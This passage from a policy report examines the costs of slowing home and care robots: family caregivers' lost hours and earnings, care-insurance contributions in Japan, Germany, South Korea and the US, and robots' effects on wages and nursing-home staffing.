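*Spillover effect of Japanese long-term care insurance as an employment promotion policy for family caregivers* (Fu, Noguchi and colleagues, 2017) compared family caregivers with other people before and after Japan introduced long-term care insurance in 2000. It found that the insurance made caregivers more likely to work, though the effect varied with sex and age. A 2006 reform that restricted help for people with milder needs generally made caregivers less likely to work.

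Another Japanese study, Kondo's *Availability of Long-Term Care Facilities and Middle-Aged People's Labor Supply in Japan* (2017), used differences in the supply of nursing home places and found no clear effect on whether middle-aged women worked. One possible reason is that most middle-aged women have no parent waiting for a place at any given time, so even a large effect on a few families would hardly show in the average.

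In 1998, Norway's national government began paying for more home care. *Lifting the Burden* (Løken, Lundberg and Riise, 2017) examined how the expansion affected the adult children of older people. Daughters with a single parent took fewer long absences from work afterward, and the effect was strongest for daughters without siblings. The study found no effect on sons. This is some of the clearest evidence that daughters fill in when paid care is lacking.

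The form of the help matters too, because cash can make it easier for a relative to stay at home, while visits from a care worker make it easier to go out to work. Germany's long-term care insurance, introduced in 1995, lets families take cash instead of services. Geyer and Korfhage (2015), in *Long-term care reform and the labor supply of household members*, compared affected households with others before and after the insurance began. Men who lived with someone needing care worked less afterwards, while women's work did not change significantly.

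Together, these studies suggest that paid care frees relatives' time, but that only some of that time goes into paid work. A daughter who already has a job may miss fewer days, and a retired wife may get more sleep. If robots added hours of care that families could rely on, they would probably also help some families a lot while changing national employment only slightly.

### What caregiving costs

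*Social Loss of Care Leavers* (Kishida, 2025) provides the most careful Japanese estimate of lost earnings. In the year to September 2022, 106,200 people left a job to give care, and 75 percent of them were women. Kishida used a government survey of about 1.08 million people to estimate how soon such people return to work. After two years, 64 percent still had no job. Among people aged 45 to 54 who left a job for any reason and stayed out of work for two years, about 13 percent of the women had left to give care, compared with 2 percent of the men.

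Caregivers who left their jobs had earned an average of ¥2.24 million a year, compared with about ¥3 million for a typical worker over 40, after adjusting for the mix of men and women. About 70 percent had been in part-time, temporary or other non-regular jobs. Those in regular jobs had more to lose. Their pay averaged ¥4.29 million before they left and ¥2.57 million if they found work again, because most could only return to non-regular jobs.

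Kishida puts the total loss at about ¥400 billion a year. This is a minimum, since it counts only the first two years after someone leaves a job. It also leaves out most of the 230,900 people who wanted a job in 2022 but weren't looking because they were giving care. Only about a third of those who had worked before had left their last job to give care. The rest had left for other reasons, and caregiving then kept them from going back.

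Most working caregivers never quit, but many cut their hours or turn down a promotion. In Japan, 72 percent of women aged 50 to 54 who give care have a job, compared with 79 percent of all women that age. For men, the figures are 89 and 93 percent. In the United States, *Elder Caregiving Frequency, Labor Force Participation, and Work* (2024) found that, among people who had worked full time, men and women who frequently gave care were less likely to be in the labor force, and men aged 25 to 49 who stayed employed worked 5.5 fewer hours a week. None of these comparisons shows that caregiving caused the whole difference.

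Lost earnings also reduce pensions. Kishida's research describes a growing group of unmarried people in Japan who live with and care for a parent. If one of them quits work, the household may have only the parent's pension to live on. When the parent dies, the caregiver may be 60, with no job, few savings and a small pension of their own.

The OECD links intense caregiving to worse mental health and earlier retirement. In very rare cases, the strain may contribute to violence. *The Care Worker Is Not Human* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng, cites Japanese government surveys that recorded at least 486 deaths of older people between 2006 and 2024 from abuse by relatives or others caring for them at home. The commentary argues that a robot would at least never lose its temper from exhaustion.

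### Would a home robot give families time back?

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a robot in a caregiver's home. Brian Marquis has a brain injury and dementia, and his wife Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after him. O'Brien reports that they couldn't find enough paid help in New Hampshire. A university laboratory now runs a Stretch 4 in their apartment. This wheeled robot has a telescoping arm and costs nearly $30,000.

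Several times a day the robot leaves its charger to prompt Brian to eat, drink, take his medicine or exercise, and it plays a workout video for him. When he goes into the bathroom, it reminds him to wash. Brenda says the robot saves her hours of work a day. She used to pay for grocery delivery because she was afraid to leave him alone for long, but now she goes to the store herself.

So a robot could free more time than it spends working. If a wife stays home only because her husband needs watching, a few minutes of prompts from a robot may let her go out for three hours. Much family care consists of being present. On days when they gave care, 39 percent of American eldercare providers did so partly through leisure activities such as talking or watching television together, while 42 percent did household tasks such as cooking. A robot that keeps someone safe could therefore help a family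 even if it could not yet lift anyone.

One couple is very little evidence. Both are 59, a research team supports the robot, and nobody has published a measurement of the hours it saves. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026) reports positive feedback from a series of home tests, including less stress for caregivers, but gives no numbers. An earlier trial, described in the University of Illinois' *Home is where the robot is*, provided more physical help. A man who controlled a Stretch robot with small head movements learned to scratch his head and feed himself, with assistance from a doctoral student in occupational therapy.

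A robot can also create work for the family. yam News' *When a Robot Keeps Elders Company, What Does the Family Do Less Of?* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary on the Marquis case, points out that somebody has to update the schedule, check the battery, step in when the older person refuses and notice when a sensor fails. The university says its system needs no daily maintenance, which may be true while engineers are easy to reach. Wright observed that care robots needed care in a home with paid staff, and in a family's home that work would fall to a relative. If the robot watched Brian for two hours a day while Brenda did chores, but she spent half an hour a day managing it, she would gain an hour and a half.

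In October 2026, Kim Young-sun, a professor of gerontology at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, presented two surveys of what Koreans want from care robots. The surveys covered 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community and 115 nursing home workers, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026).

The older people mostly wanted help with safety. About 33 percent chose being checked on while they bathe or use the bathroom. About 31 percent chose help getting to the bathroom at night, and about the same share chose help with cognitive decline, such as checking the gas and the front door. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about nine percentage points, so their order is unreliable. The workers' top priority was moving people, for example from a bed to a wheelchair.

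Neither survey asked family caregivers, but the tasks in the older people's answers resemble the work that wakes a daughter at 3 a.m. or keeps a husband from leaving the house. About 41 percent of the older people thought a robot would be hard to use, 32 percent didn't want one touching their body, and 30 percent feared that fewer people would come to see them. If a robot made a son's visits less necessary, he might gain free time, but his mother might prefer that he spend it with her.

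As in nursing homes, a slowdown could exempt simpler devices. A door sensor, a bed alarm and a speaker that gives reminders could do part of what the Stretch does for the Marquis couple. The Stretch is a borderline case, since it can fetch and hold things but moves on wheels and does few tasks well. Families would lose more from a slowdown if robots became able to lift, wash and dress people in ordinary homes. According to the ifeng commentary, care homes are likely to get such robots first, because their rooms are more alike and trained staff are present. A delay would then affect many families indirectly, by leaving care workers with less time to spare.

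### Pricing the ten missing hours

In the invented town introduced at the start of this report, slowing robots removes 10 of the 100 hours of care, and because the fee is fixed, no new workers make up the loss. Relatives would supply at most 10 hours, if they made up the whole loss.

The simplest way to price the families' extra work is the replacement wage, which is what it would cost to hire someone to do it. AARP uses an American average of $20.41 an hour, close to the town's $20. At $20, the extra work is worth $200 a week. Another way is to count the earnings families lose. Japanese people who quit to give care had earned about three quarters of a typical older worker's pay, so this example uses $15 an hour. The Japanese ratio compares yearly pay and partly reflects shorter hours, so the hourly gap is probably smaller. The last two columns split each cost between women and men, using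 the OECD's figure of 61 percent women.

| Way of pricing the 10 hours | Cost per week | Women's part | Men's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement wage of $20 | $200 | $122 | $78 |
| Lost earnings, if each hour of care replaces an hour of work | $150 | $91.50 | $58.50 |
| Lost earnings, if half the hours replace work | $75 | $45.75 | $29.25 |
| Lost earnings, if one caregiver quits a 30-hour job | $450 | $274.50 | $175.50 |

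The last row is the highest because caregivers can't always fit a job around care. Ten hours of care spread over five mornings can make a 30-hour job impossible. Women make up 75 percent of the people in Japan who quit their jobs to give care, and applying that share raises the women's part of the last row to about $338.

Valuing care by lost earnings counts a retired wife's time as worth nothing, because she has no wage to lose. This makes the method a poor guide in a country where a fifth of family caregivers are over 70. Valuing care at the replacement wage counts all her hours but leaves out the promotion that a younger caregiver gives up. If the price of care can rise instead, only about 5.3 hours are lost, and the figures in the first three rows fall by roughly half.

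Governments can compensate family caregivers more easily than frail older people, because most caregivers will outlive the delay. Germany already pays pension contributions for many of them. About half of OECD countries offer some paid leave, though the OECD notes that the pay doesn't necessarily make up for lost wages. In the United States, a bill that AARP supports would give working caregivers a tax credit, but a retired wife caring for her husband would get nothing. The credit would be at most $5,000 a year, less than half of the $10,400 that ten hours a week would come to at $20 an hour.

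## What would younger taxpayers pay?

Slowing robots would cost taxpayers money if it raised public spending on care or slowed economic growth. Under current rules, a moderate rise in care spending would cost each of them little. If Japan's care spending rose by 5 percent, a 50-year-old employee on ordinary pay would owe about ¥140 more a month in care insurance, roughly a dollar. A 30-year-old would owe only a little extra tax. Slower growth could cost both of them far more. But if robots would otherwise replace many workers and shrink the wages that fund social insurance, slowing them would protect that revenue.

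### Who pays for care and pensions now

Japan funds half of its long-term care insurance from public budgets and half from premiums. People aged 40 to 64 supply 27 percent of the total and people aged 65 and over supply 23 percent, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Health and Welfare Services for the Elderly*. At the Japan Health Insurance Association, which insures employees of mostly smaller firms, the 2026 rate is 1.62 percent of pay, split equally between employer and employee. An employee earning ¥340,000 a month therefore pays ¥2,754. For people aged 65 and over, the standard premium averages ¥6,225 a month, which most pay through a deduction from their pension. A retired person therefore often pays more than a 50-year-old employee.

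People in Japan start paying care insurance premiums at 40. A panel advising the health ministry explained in late 2025 that at around that age people become more likely to need care themselves or to have parents who do. Some members opposed a lower starting age because younger adults already bear the cost of raising children and would get little from the insurance.

Germans and South Koreans start paying for long-term care insurance with their first job. Germany's rate is 3.6 percent of wages, and the employer pays half, according to *What are the contribution rates to social security in Germany?*, a page from TK, a large health insurer. Childless people pay a surcharge of 0.6 percent from the age of 23, and TK lists lower rates for parents of two or more children. Pensioners pay the entire contribution themselves, according to SteuerGo's *How much are the contributions to long-term care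 insurance?*.

South Korea raised its long-term care insurance premium to 0.9448 percent of income in 2026, the first increase in three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Long-Term Care Insurance Premiums to Rise Next Year*. Premiums supply about 66 percent of the insurance's revenue, and national and local government supply nearly all the rest, according to *Korea's Long-Term Care Insurance*, a presentation by an official at the public insurer (Ryu, 2026). Retired people pay according to their income and property, unless a working relative's insurance covers them.

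The United States has no national insurance of this kind. Public programs pay for nearly 70 percent of paid long-term care for people of all ages, according to Penn LDI (2025), a health economics institute. Most of this comes through Medicaid, the tax-funded program for people with low incomes and few assets. Families pay 14.4 percent out of pocket, and private insurers pay 8.7 percent (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An older person with savings usually has to spend most of them before qualifying for Medicaid.

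All four countries fund pensions mainly from wages, and retired people no longer contribute. The rates below include the employer's share.

| | Japan | Germany | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care insurance rate, 2026 | 1.62% of pay | 3.6%, or 4.2% if childless | 0.9448% | none |
| People start paying it at | 40 | first job | first job | – |
| Retired people pay in | ¥6,225 a month on average | the full rate, on their pension | an amount based on income and property | ordinary taxes |
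| Users of care pay | usually 10% | what a fixed benefit leaves over | 15% at home, 20% in an institution | the full price, until Medicaid helps |
| Pension contribution | 18.3% | 18.6% | 9.5% | 12.4% |

South Korea's pension contribution rate will rise further, to 13 percent, according to The Korea Times' *From state pension to foreign workers, K-food* (2026). Health insurance contributions are additional. In Japan, pension, health and care contributions together took 29.9 percent of pay in 2025, according to figures the Japan Medical Association presented, and employees paid about half of that. People aged 75 and over pay a separate health premium, which the health ministry expects to average ¥7,989 a month in fiscal 2026 and 2027.

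### The same increase in four countries

If care became 5 percent more expensive everywhere and each government raised contributions in proportion, Germany's basic rate would go from 3.6 to 3.78 percent. A 30-year-old worker earning €3,500 a month would pay half the increase, or €3.15 a month. A pensioner with €1,500 a month would pay the full increase, or €2.70 a month, which is twice as large a share of her income.

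A 30-year-old South Korean earning ₩3.5 million a month would pay about ₩830 more, well under a dollar, and her retired father would pay nothing if her insurance covered him. According to WHO's *WKC Policy Series on Long-Term Care No. 5*, there is a large transfer between generations in South Korea because younger people contribute but can rarely claim.

In Japan, the 30-year-old's premium would stay at zero while a 75-year-old's rose by about ¥311 a month. In the United States, taxpayers would cover Medicaid's part of the increase. A nursing home resident who pays $10,000 a month from her own savings would owe another $500.

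### Dividing a 5 percent increase in Japan

An increase of 5 percent is close to the 4.7 percent in the invented town when the price of care could move freely.

For fiscal 2026, Japan's health ministry budgeted ¥3.756 trillion from people aged 40 to 64. Since this group supplies 27 percent of the money, the whole bill is

¥3.756 trillion / 0.27 ≈ ¥13.9 trillion

and 5 percent of that is about ¥696 billion a year.

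| Who pays | Share | Extra per year | Extra per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 40 to 64, with their employers | 27% | ¥188 billion | about ¥4,490 |
| People aged 65 and over | 23% | ¥160 billion | about ¥4,460 |
| National government | 25% | ¥174 billion | about ¥1,400 per resident of any age |
| Prefectures and municipalities | 25% | ¥174 billion | about ¥1,400 per resident of any age |

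The rate would rise from 1.62 to 1.70 percent, and the employee on ¥340,000 a month would pay another ¥138 a month, not counting the levy on bonuses. The employer would pay the same amount and might recover some of it through smaller raises. These figures are probably a little high, because the ministry's estimate of spending in 2026 is about 20 percent above actual spending in 2024. The ministry corrects any overpayment two years later.

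Frail people who use care would pay more per head than anyone else. After monthly caps, their charges cover about 7.6 percent of the cost of care, according to the health ministry. If higher fees caused the increase, about 6 million users would pay about ¥57 billion, or nearly ¥10,000 each a year.

The increase would be small compared with the effect of aging. Jiji Press' *Fiscal Panel Calls for Ability-Based Fees for Care Services* (2025) reports that care costs will rise from ¥14.3 trillion in fiscal 2025 to a projected ¥27.6 trillion in fiscal 2040. That is growth of about 4.5 percent a year, so a 5 percent increase would equal a little over one year of growth.

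The bill could fall while fees stayed fixed, as it did in the invented town, but this is unlikely to last, because a shortage of workers eventually raises what contributors pay. Japan is raising its care fees by 2.03 percent in fiscal 2026, partly so that care workers' pay can keep up with other jobs. The health ministry also set aside ¥192 billion in emergency support for wages and working conditions.

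### Three ways to meet a higher bill

A government can raise contributions, which would charge working-age people first, from age 40 in Japan and from their first job in Germany and South Korea, as well as pensioners where they contribute. Japan has shifted part of the cost to older people as their numbers have grown. The share paid by people aged 40 to 64 has fallen from 33 percent in 2000 to 27 percent now, according to the health ministry, while the share paid by people aged 65 and over has risen from 17 to 23 percent. In Germany, a plan from the health minister, Nina Warken, would raise the surcharge for people without children from 0.6 to 0.7 percent, according to IamExpat's *Germany to raise care insurance contributions for people without kids*.

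Higher contributions are unpopular with younger voters, who are angry about their take-home pay. Kanda (2026) writes in *Key Takeaways from the Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management* that the Japanese government's main economic policy for 2026 prioritizes lowering working people's contributions.

The alternative is to give people less, which burdens frail older people and their families first. The Japanese fiscal panel wanted users to pay according to their means, since the top 30 percent of older households by income have at least ¥10 million in savings on average. The government put off a decision on charging more users the higher rates (Jiji Press, *Efforts to Reduce Burden on Working Generation Still Limited*). In July 2026 the ruling parties agreed to prepare a plan for older people's medical charges by the end of the year (Jiji Press, *LDP, JIP Agree on Social Security Reform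 Outline*, 2026). In Germany, a draft law would cut the pension contributions that care insurance pays for family caregivers (Alzheimer Europe, *Reform of long-term care insurance in Germany*, 2026).

Younger taxpayers can also bear the cost of smaller entitlements, but later in life. If a government permanently raises the user charge from 10 to 20 percent, today's 85-year-old pays the higher charge for a few years, while today's 35-year-old contributes for decades and then pays it too.

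Government borrowing shifts the cost to people who are young now or not yet born. Japan's finance ministry says that taxes do not cover the public share of social security, so the country borrows and leaves the burden to its children and grandchildren. Borrowing funds ¥29.6 trillion, or 24 percent, of the ¥122.3 trillion national budget for fiscal 2026, according to the health ministry. If the national government borrowed its whole ¥174 billion share of the increase each year for five years, it would add ¥870 billion to the debt before interest, or about ¥7,000 per resident. Inflation could shift some of the cost to savers, many of whom are old, by reducing the real value of government debt.

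South Korea can put off higher contributions for a while by spending its reserves. Ryu's slides suggest, with question marks, that spending could exceed income from 2026 and that the reserves could be gone by 2031. Workers in the 2030s, some of whom are still at school today, would then face a larger increase.

### Slower growth could cost more than dearer care

The ¥696 billion in the Japanese example is only about 0.1 percent of the country's GDP, judging by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's budget summary *社会保障の給付と負担の現状（2026年度予算ベース）*, which puts care benefits at 2.1 percent of GDP. Japanese governments collect roughly a third of GDP in taxes and social contributions. If slowing robots left the economy 1 percent smaller, governments would lose around ¥2.3 trillion a year in revenue, more than three times the extra cost of care.

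One percent is small compared with published estimates of what AI could add. RAND's upper bound was more than 40 percent after ten years. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't measure the cost of slowing robots alone, but it suggests that contributors should worry more about growth than about their care premiums.

### When robots would shrink the insurance funds

Social insurance contributions depend on wages, so they don't automatically rise with output. Suppose a Japanese company replaces a 45-year-old worker who earns ¥4 million a year with a robot. At the 2025 rates, the pension, health and care funds lose about ¥1.2 million a year in contributions. The company saves the wage and its half of the contributions, about ¥4.6 million. If the robot costs ¥2 million a year (an invented figure), profit rises by ¥2.6 million, and a profit tax of around 30 percent brings in about ¥780,000.

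The government as a whole then loses a net ¥420,000 or so a year, plus the worker's income tax. The social insurance funds lose the full ¥1.2 million, because the profit tax goes to the general budget. Part of the loss is temporary, since someone who contributes less to a pension also draws a smaller one later.

Slowing robots can protect the funds, especially if robots would otherwise leave many people out of work or on lower pay. If a replaced worker soon finds another job at the same wage, the funds lose nothing and the government gains the tax on the extra profit. Contributions also don't fall when a robot does a job no one would take, which is the more likely case in care homes that can't fill their vacancies. They would rise if robots let a daughter keep her job instead of leaving it to care for a parent. So protecting revenue is a stronger reason to slow robots in warehouses and factories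 with plenty of applicants than in nursing homes. The need for revenue also gives contributors a reason to want some protection for other workers' wages, though they would pay part of those wages through higher prices.

A government could instead let robots spread and change what it taxes. It could tax company profits more heavily and transfer the money to the insurance funds. It could also raise consumption taxes, which retired people pay too. Japan's cabinet, by contrast, approved a lower consumption tax on food in August 2026 (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026).

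A tax on robots themselves would replace the lost contributions more directly, but officials would have to decide which machines count as robots. It would also make robots more expensive for care homes with unfilled jobs, where they don't threaten anyone's wages. The best-known precedent is a much milder measure from South Korea, which decided in 2017 to reduce tax relief for investment in automation. Companies had been able to deduct 3 to 7 percent of such investments from their tax bills, depending on their size, and the change lowered this by up to two percentage points. Journalists called it the world's first robot tax, although companies still received a subsidy.

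A government that limited the number of robots could also raise money by selling permits for them instead of giving the permits away. At the $200,000 per robot that Plan A suggests, and an assumed exchange rate of ¥150 to the dollar, 25,000 permits would bring in ¥750 billion, enough to cover the 5 percent increase in Japan's care bill. Buyers would pay that much only if robots were very productive, and care homes would need either an exemption or help with the price.

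### Public money would buy many of the robots

Care robots would cost contributors money. Japan's extra budget for fiscal 2025 included ¥22 billion to help care providers adopt new technology, work together and improve their management, along with smaller sums for development. In South Korea, care insurance already pays up to ₩1.6 million a year per person for equipment such as adjustable beds and sensors that detect a wet diaper. Ryu describes a scheme that can cover new devices provisionally while officials review whether they work.

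General-purpose robots would cost far more. If Japan's care insurance bought a million home robots at $30,000 each, about the price of the Stretch, and each lasted five years, it would spend $6 billion a year. That is ¥900 billion at the same exchange rate, more than the 5 percent increase. Each robot would cost ¥75,000 a month before repairs. Monthly limits on home care in Japan run from about ¥50,000 to ¥362,000, so a robot could save money if it replaced many visits to someone with severe needs, but it would add to the cost of care for someone who needs only a weekly bath. Contributors would avoid this spending during a delay, and robots might be cheaper and more reliable by the end of it.

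### How the costs add up over a lifetime

A South Korean who is 25 today will pay rising pension contributions for most of her working life. Her health contributions may rise even faster. Yoon (2025), in *South Koreans may have to pay as much as 25% of income*, reports a study projecting that public health insurance could take a quarter of income by 2072, when she will be 71. Projections that far ahead are very uncertain. The Japan Medical Association points out that an official forecast in 2018 put Japan's health contribution rate for 2025 at 10.8 percent of pay, but the actual rate was 10 percent.

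She may also face a shortage of care workers. About 66 percent of South Korea's active care workers were 60 or older in 2024, according to Ryu, and very few younger people are joining. Most of today's workers will probably have retired by the time her parents, now in their fifties, need care. If robots are still scarce then, she could have to pay higher contributions and also care for her parents herself.

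A young taxpayer will probably need care herself in the 2080s. A five-year delay now would hardly affect the robots available to her then, and she has more to gain from safer AI than her grandparents do because she has more years ahead of her. A contributor who is 60 today may need care in about 20 years, so a delay that lasted into the 2040s could leave him without a robot after he had helped to pay for other people's care.

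## Which workers would gain from restraint, and which would lose?

Slowing general-purpose robots would help people whose work the robots could soon do for less money, such as warehouse packers. It would help truck drivers less, because a policy aimed at general-purpose robots would not cover self-driving trucks, which do only one job. Care workers might lose more than they gain. Japanese nursing homes that bought robots seem to have hired more people and had less trouble keeping them, although the robots were mostly bed sensors and lifting aids.

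### How a robot can lower or raise pay

When a robot takes over some tasks, an employer needs fewer hours of human work to produce the same amount. Economists call this the replacement effect, or displacement, and it pushes pay down. Robots also push pay up through the productivity effect, because the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the employer needs more of the work that robots can't do. Each hour of that work is also worth more, because more output depends on it.

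Suppose a warehouse needs ten hours of work for every 100 parcels, six for lifting and four for everything else. If robots do the lifting, it needs only four hours. To keep all its workers busy, it would have to handle two and a half times as many parcels. Lower prices are unlikely to attract that much business, so some workers would have to look for jobs elsewhere, which would hold down pay nearby.

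Displaced workers can also move into tasks that didn't exist before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that automation works out better for workers when it comes with new tasks that need a lot of human labor, but says it is unclear whether AI will create many. It adds that some economists expect much lower wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how total pay changes as fewer tasks need people. Apart from growth in the rest of the economy, total pay depends on the share of tasks that still need people, multiplied by a factor for how much technology raises the value of human work in those tasks. If the share falls from 20 to 10 percent, the factor has to double to keep total pay where it was. If the share then falls to 1 percent, the factor has to grow another tenfold.

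### What factory robots did to jobs and wages

Most of the evidence is about industrial robots, which weld, paint and move parts in factories. The best-known study, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, compares American commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. Some zones had more of the industries that later installed robots. Before 1990, employment and wages in these zones changed much as they did elsewhere, which makes it more likely that robots caused the later differences.

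One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, a business school. For someone earning $40,000 a year, the wage cut is about $170. The effects were larger in the areas that used the robots.

The American result may not have lasted. Eggleston and colleagues cite a later study that used the same method and found that the effect on local employment eventually became positive.

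In Germany, robots reduced factory jobs but not total employment. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The adjustment of labor markets to robots*, compared German regions between 1994 and 2014 and followed individual workers. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot, or roughly 275,000 in total, offset by new service jobs. People who already worked in the factories mostly kept their jobs, and many switched to other work for the same employer. Young people bore the loss, because factories hired fewer of them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that stable employment can hide that an occupation is closing to a new generation.

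*Robots and employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2020) found that Japanese industries that faced larger drops in robot prices between 1978 and 2017 bought more robots and also employed more people. The price drops differed because industries use different types of robot, and some types fell in price faster than others. Carmakers do a lot of welding, for example, so cheaper welding robots gave them a stronger reason to buy than they gave electronics companies, which mostly assemble parts.

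These results can all be right. The productivity effect is stronger when demand grows quickly or when a company can export what it makes, as Japanese carmakers did worldwide. Results also depend on whether a study compares companies or regions. Companies that adopt robots usually grow and hire, while the share of their income that goes to workers falls. Some of their growth may come at the expense of competitors, so a study of companies can find gains where a study of regions finds losses.

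The American estimate is a poor guide to a future with many general-purpose robots. Plan A's cap of 80 million American robots in 2032 comes to nearly 500 for every thousand workers. If each robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent, that many would lower them by about 200 percent, which is impossible. The actual effect could be large in either direction.

### Aging itself brings robots

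Countries with fewer workers have a stronger reason to automate. In *Demographics and automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that middle-aged people do much of the manual work in production. As a population ages, these workers become scarce and expensive, so companies buy more robots and inventors work harder on them. Eggleston and colleagues report that demographic differences explain much of the variation in industrial robot use among rich countries.

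This makes it harder to blame robots for what happens to workers in aging societies. If a region has many robots and few factory workers, the worker shortage may have come before the robots. It also means restraint would interfere most with the market where employers most want robots.

Under the theory, robots that a country develops and adopts because it is aging should never push wages there below their level before it aged, since high wages made the robots worth buying. But pay could still end up lower than it would have been under restraint. If aging alone would raise a machinist's pay from $20 to $26 an hour, and robots then brought it down to $23, the machinist would earn $3 an hour more than before but $3 less than under a ban on the robots.

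The prediction also doesn't cover countries that adopt robots because the technology has improved worldwide. General-purpose robots are a better example of this than welding arms, because recent advances in AI are a major reason companies are building them. An Italian factory might buy a Chinese humanoid robot because it has become cheap, even if Italian workers aren't scarce.

### Which jobs general-purpose robots could reach

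Industrial robots work best at repetitive tasks in places built around them. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) says these robots affect only the roughly 7.5 percent of workers in manufacturing, while robots that can walk, handle objects and deal with people could reach services, which employ about 80 percent of workers in some rich countries. A worker who loses a factory job to a robot can now look for work in a shop or a hotel, but that will be harder if the same type of robot can work in all three places.

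In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) estimated which American jobs such robots might affect. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over the ground, and had a language model score how closely each relates to 52 human abilities. They then scored 774 occupations by how much each relies on those abilities. In the table, zero is the average occupation and one is a standard deviation above it. The last column gives a similar score for AI that works with language.

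| Type of work | Robot exposure | Language AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Factory production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support, including care aides | 0.00 | −0.36 |
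| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |

Exposure to robots is higher in jobs with low pay, little required education and few women. If restraint protected these jobs, most of the workers who gained would be men, whereas most of the family caregivers who would have to fill gaps in care are women. But a high exposure score doesn't mean that robots will take a job. Sartor and colleagues call their results an upper bound. They assume that robots will gain abilities they don't yet have, and they don't account for what the robots would cost.

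*What work can robots do?* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, instead looks at what robots can do today. It estimates that they can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, or 34 percent of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work score high, while nursing and general repair score low. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further behind in jobs where robots could do more of the work. This is a correlation, and other changes, such as foreign competition, may have hurt the same jobs.

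Cost is the main obstacle to using robots for now. Anthropic finds that robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that reaching 10 percent would take 40 years if prices keep falling at their past rate. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, puts that rate at about 3 percent a year. Prices would then fall by about 70 percent over 40 years. At 10 percent a year, the same drop would take less than 12 years.

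Restraint over the next decade could protect many wages if robots get cheaper quickly, but it would protect few if they get cheaper slowly, because few robots would then be cheap enough to threaten wages.

Packers have some of the clearest reasons to favor restraint. Robots can do 97 percent of packing work, and packing is among the jobs where they come closest to competing on cost. Welders are safer for now because, although a robot can weld, automating the rest of the job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking the result, would cost about five times as much as having a person do it. A general-purpose robot might eventually do those tasks, so welders could also gain from a slowdown.

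Drivers would gain much less. Their jobs score high in both studies, but the machine most likely to replace a truck driver is a self-driving truck. Restraint on general-purpose robots would not cover those trucks, welding arms, or the wheeled carts that carry shelves around warehouses. The American factory workers whose losses Acemoglu and Restrepo measured would also gain much less, because the best evidence that robots lower wages comes from machines that restraint would mostly not cover.

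Restraint could also bring new competition for the jobs it protects. If robots were scarce, companies would compete for people to do manual work, which would raise pay. But millions of office workers displaced by AI might then apply for the same jobs, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. A packer could keep a job because of restraint and still see little increase in pay.

### What happened to care workers in Japan

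The most direct evidence on care jobs comes from *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee, Iizuka and Xi, May 2026 version), a study of 857 nursing homes. In 2017, 26 percent of the homes had at least one robot, most often a monitoring robot. Homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff than similar homes without them, depending on the type of worker.

That comparison can't show whether robots caused the difference. A home with severe staff shortages might buy robots because it can't hire, which would make robots look worse for employment than they are. Eggleston and colleagues therefore compared prefectures that planned to subsidize many robots with those that planned to subsidize few. The subsidies typically covered half the price, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000). Plans for 2017 ranged from no subsidized robots in some prefectures to more than one per nursing home in another.

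This method measures the robots' effect only if the plans were connected to staffing only through the robots. The table shows its results alongside those of the simple comparison.

| Difference at homes with robots | Simple comparison | Using subsidy plans |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4%* | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% |
| All staff on regular contracts | +5%* | −4%* |
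| All staff on flexible contracts | +8%* | +76% |

*\* Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.*

All of the growth was in flexible jobs, which are often part-time or temporary and come with fewer benefits. The number of care workers on such contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. About a third of managers called retention a problem, and the subsidy method suggests that having a robot made them about 26 percentage points less likely to do so. But the measured effect on turnover itself was too small to distinguish from zero.

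The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The average home had 80 employees, so a 26 percent increase would mean that a few sensors or lifting aids led it to add about 21 people. The subsidy method is also weakened by the way local governments began their plans, which was to ask nursing homes whether they wanted robots. An ambitious plan may therefore partly reflect how ambitious the homes already were. However, Eggleston and colleagues show that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets beforehand.

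It is also unclear whether the homes paid for more hours of work, because the survey didn't record hours. A home that replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers has more staff but provides no more hours of care. The January 2021 version of the paper offers some support for this reading. In that version, robots reduced the share of revenue that homes spent on wages by 7.7 percentage points and had no clear effect on revenue growth. A home is unlikely to employ a quarter more people while spending a smaller share of its revenue on wages unless many of them work short hours or earn less.

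The 2021 version also found that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly pay by about 22 percent. The estimated fall for care workers was 3 to 6 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Eggleston and colleagues suggested that monitoring robots had reduced night shifts, which may be why nurses earned less. The 2026 version mentions the fall in pay only in an appendix, so the pay finding deserves less weight than the findings on staffing.

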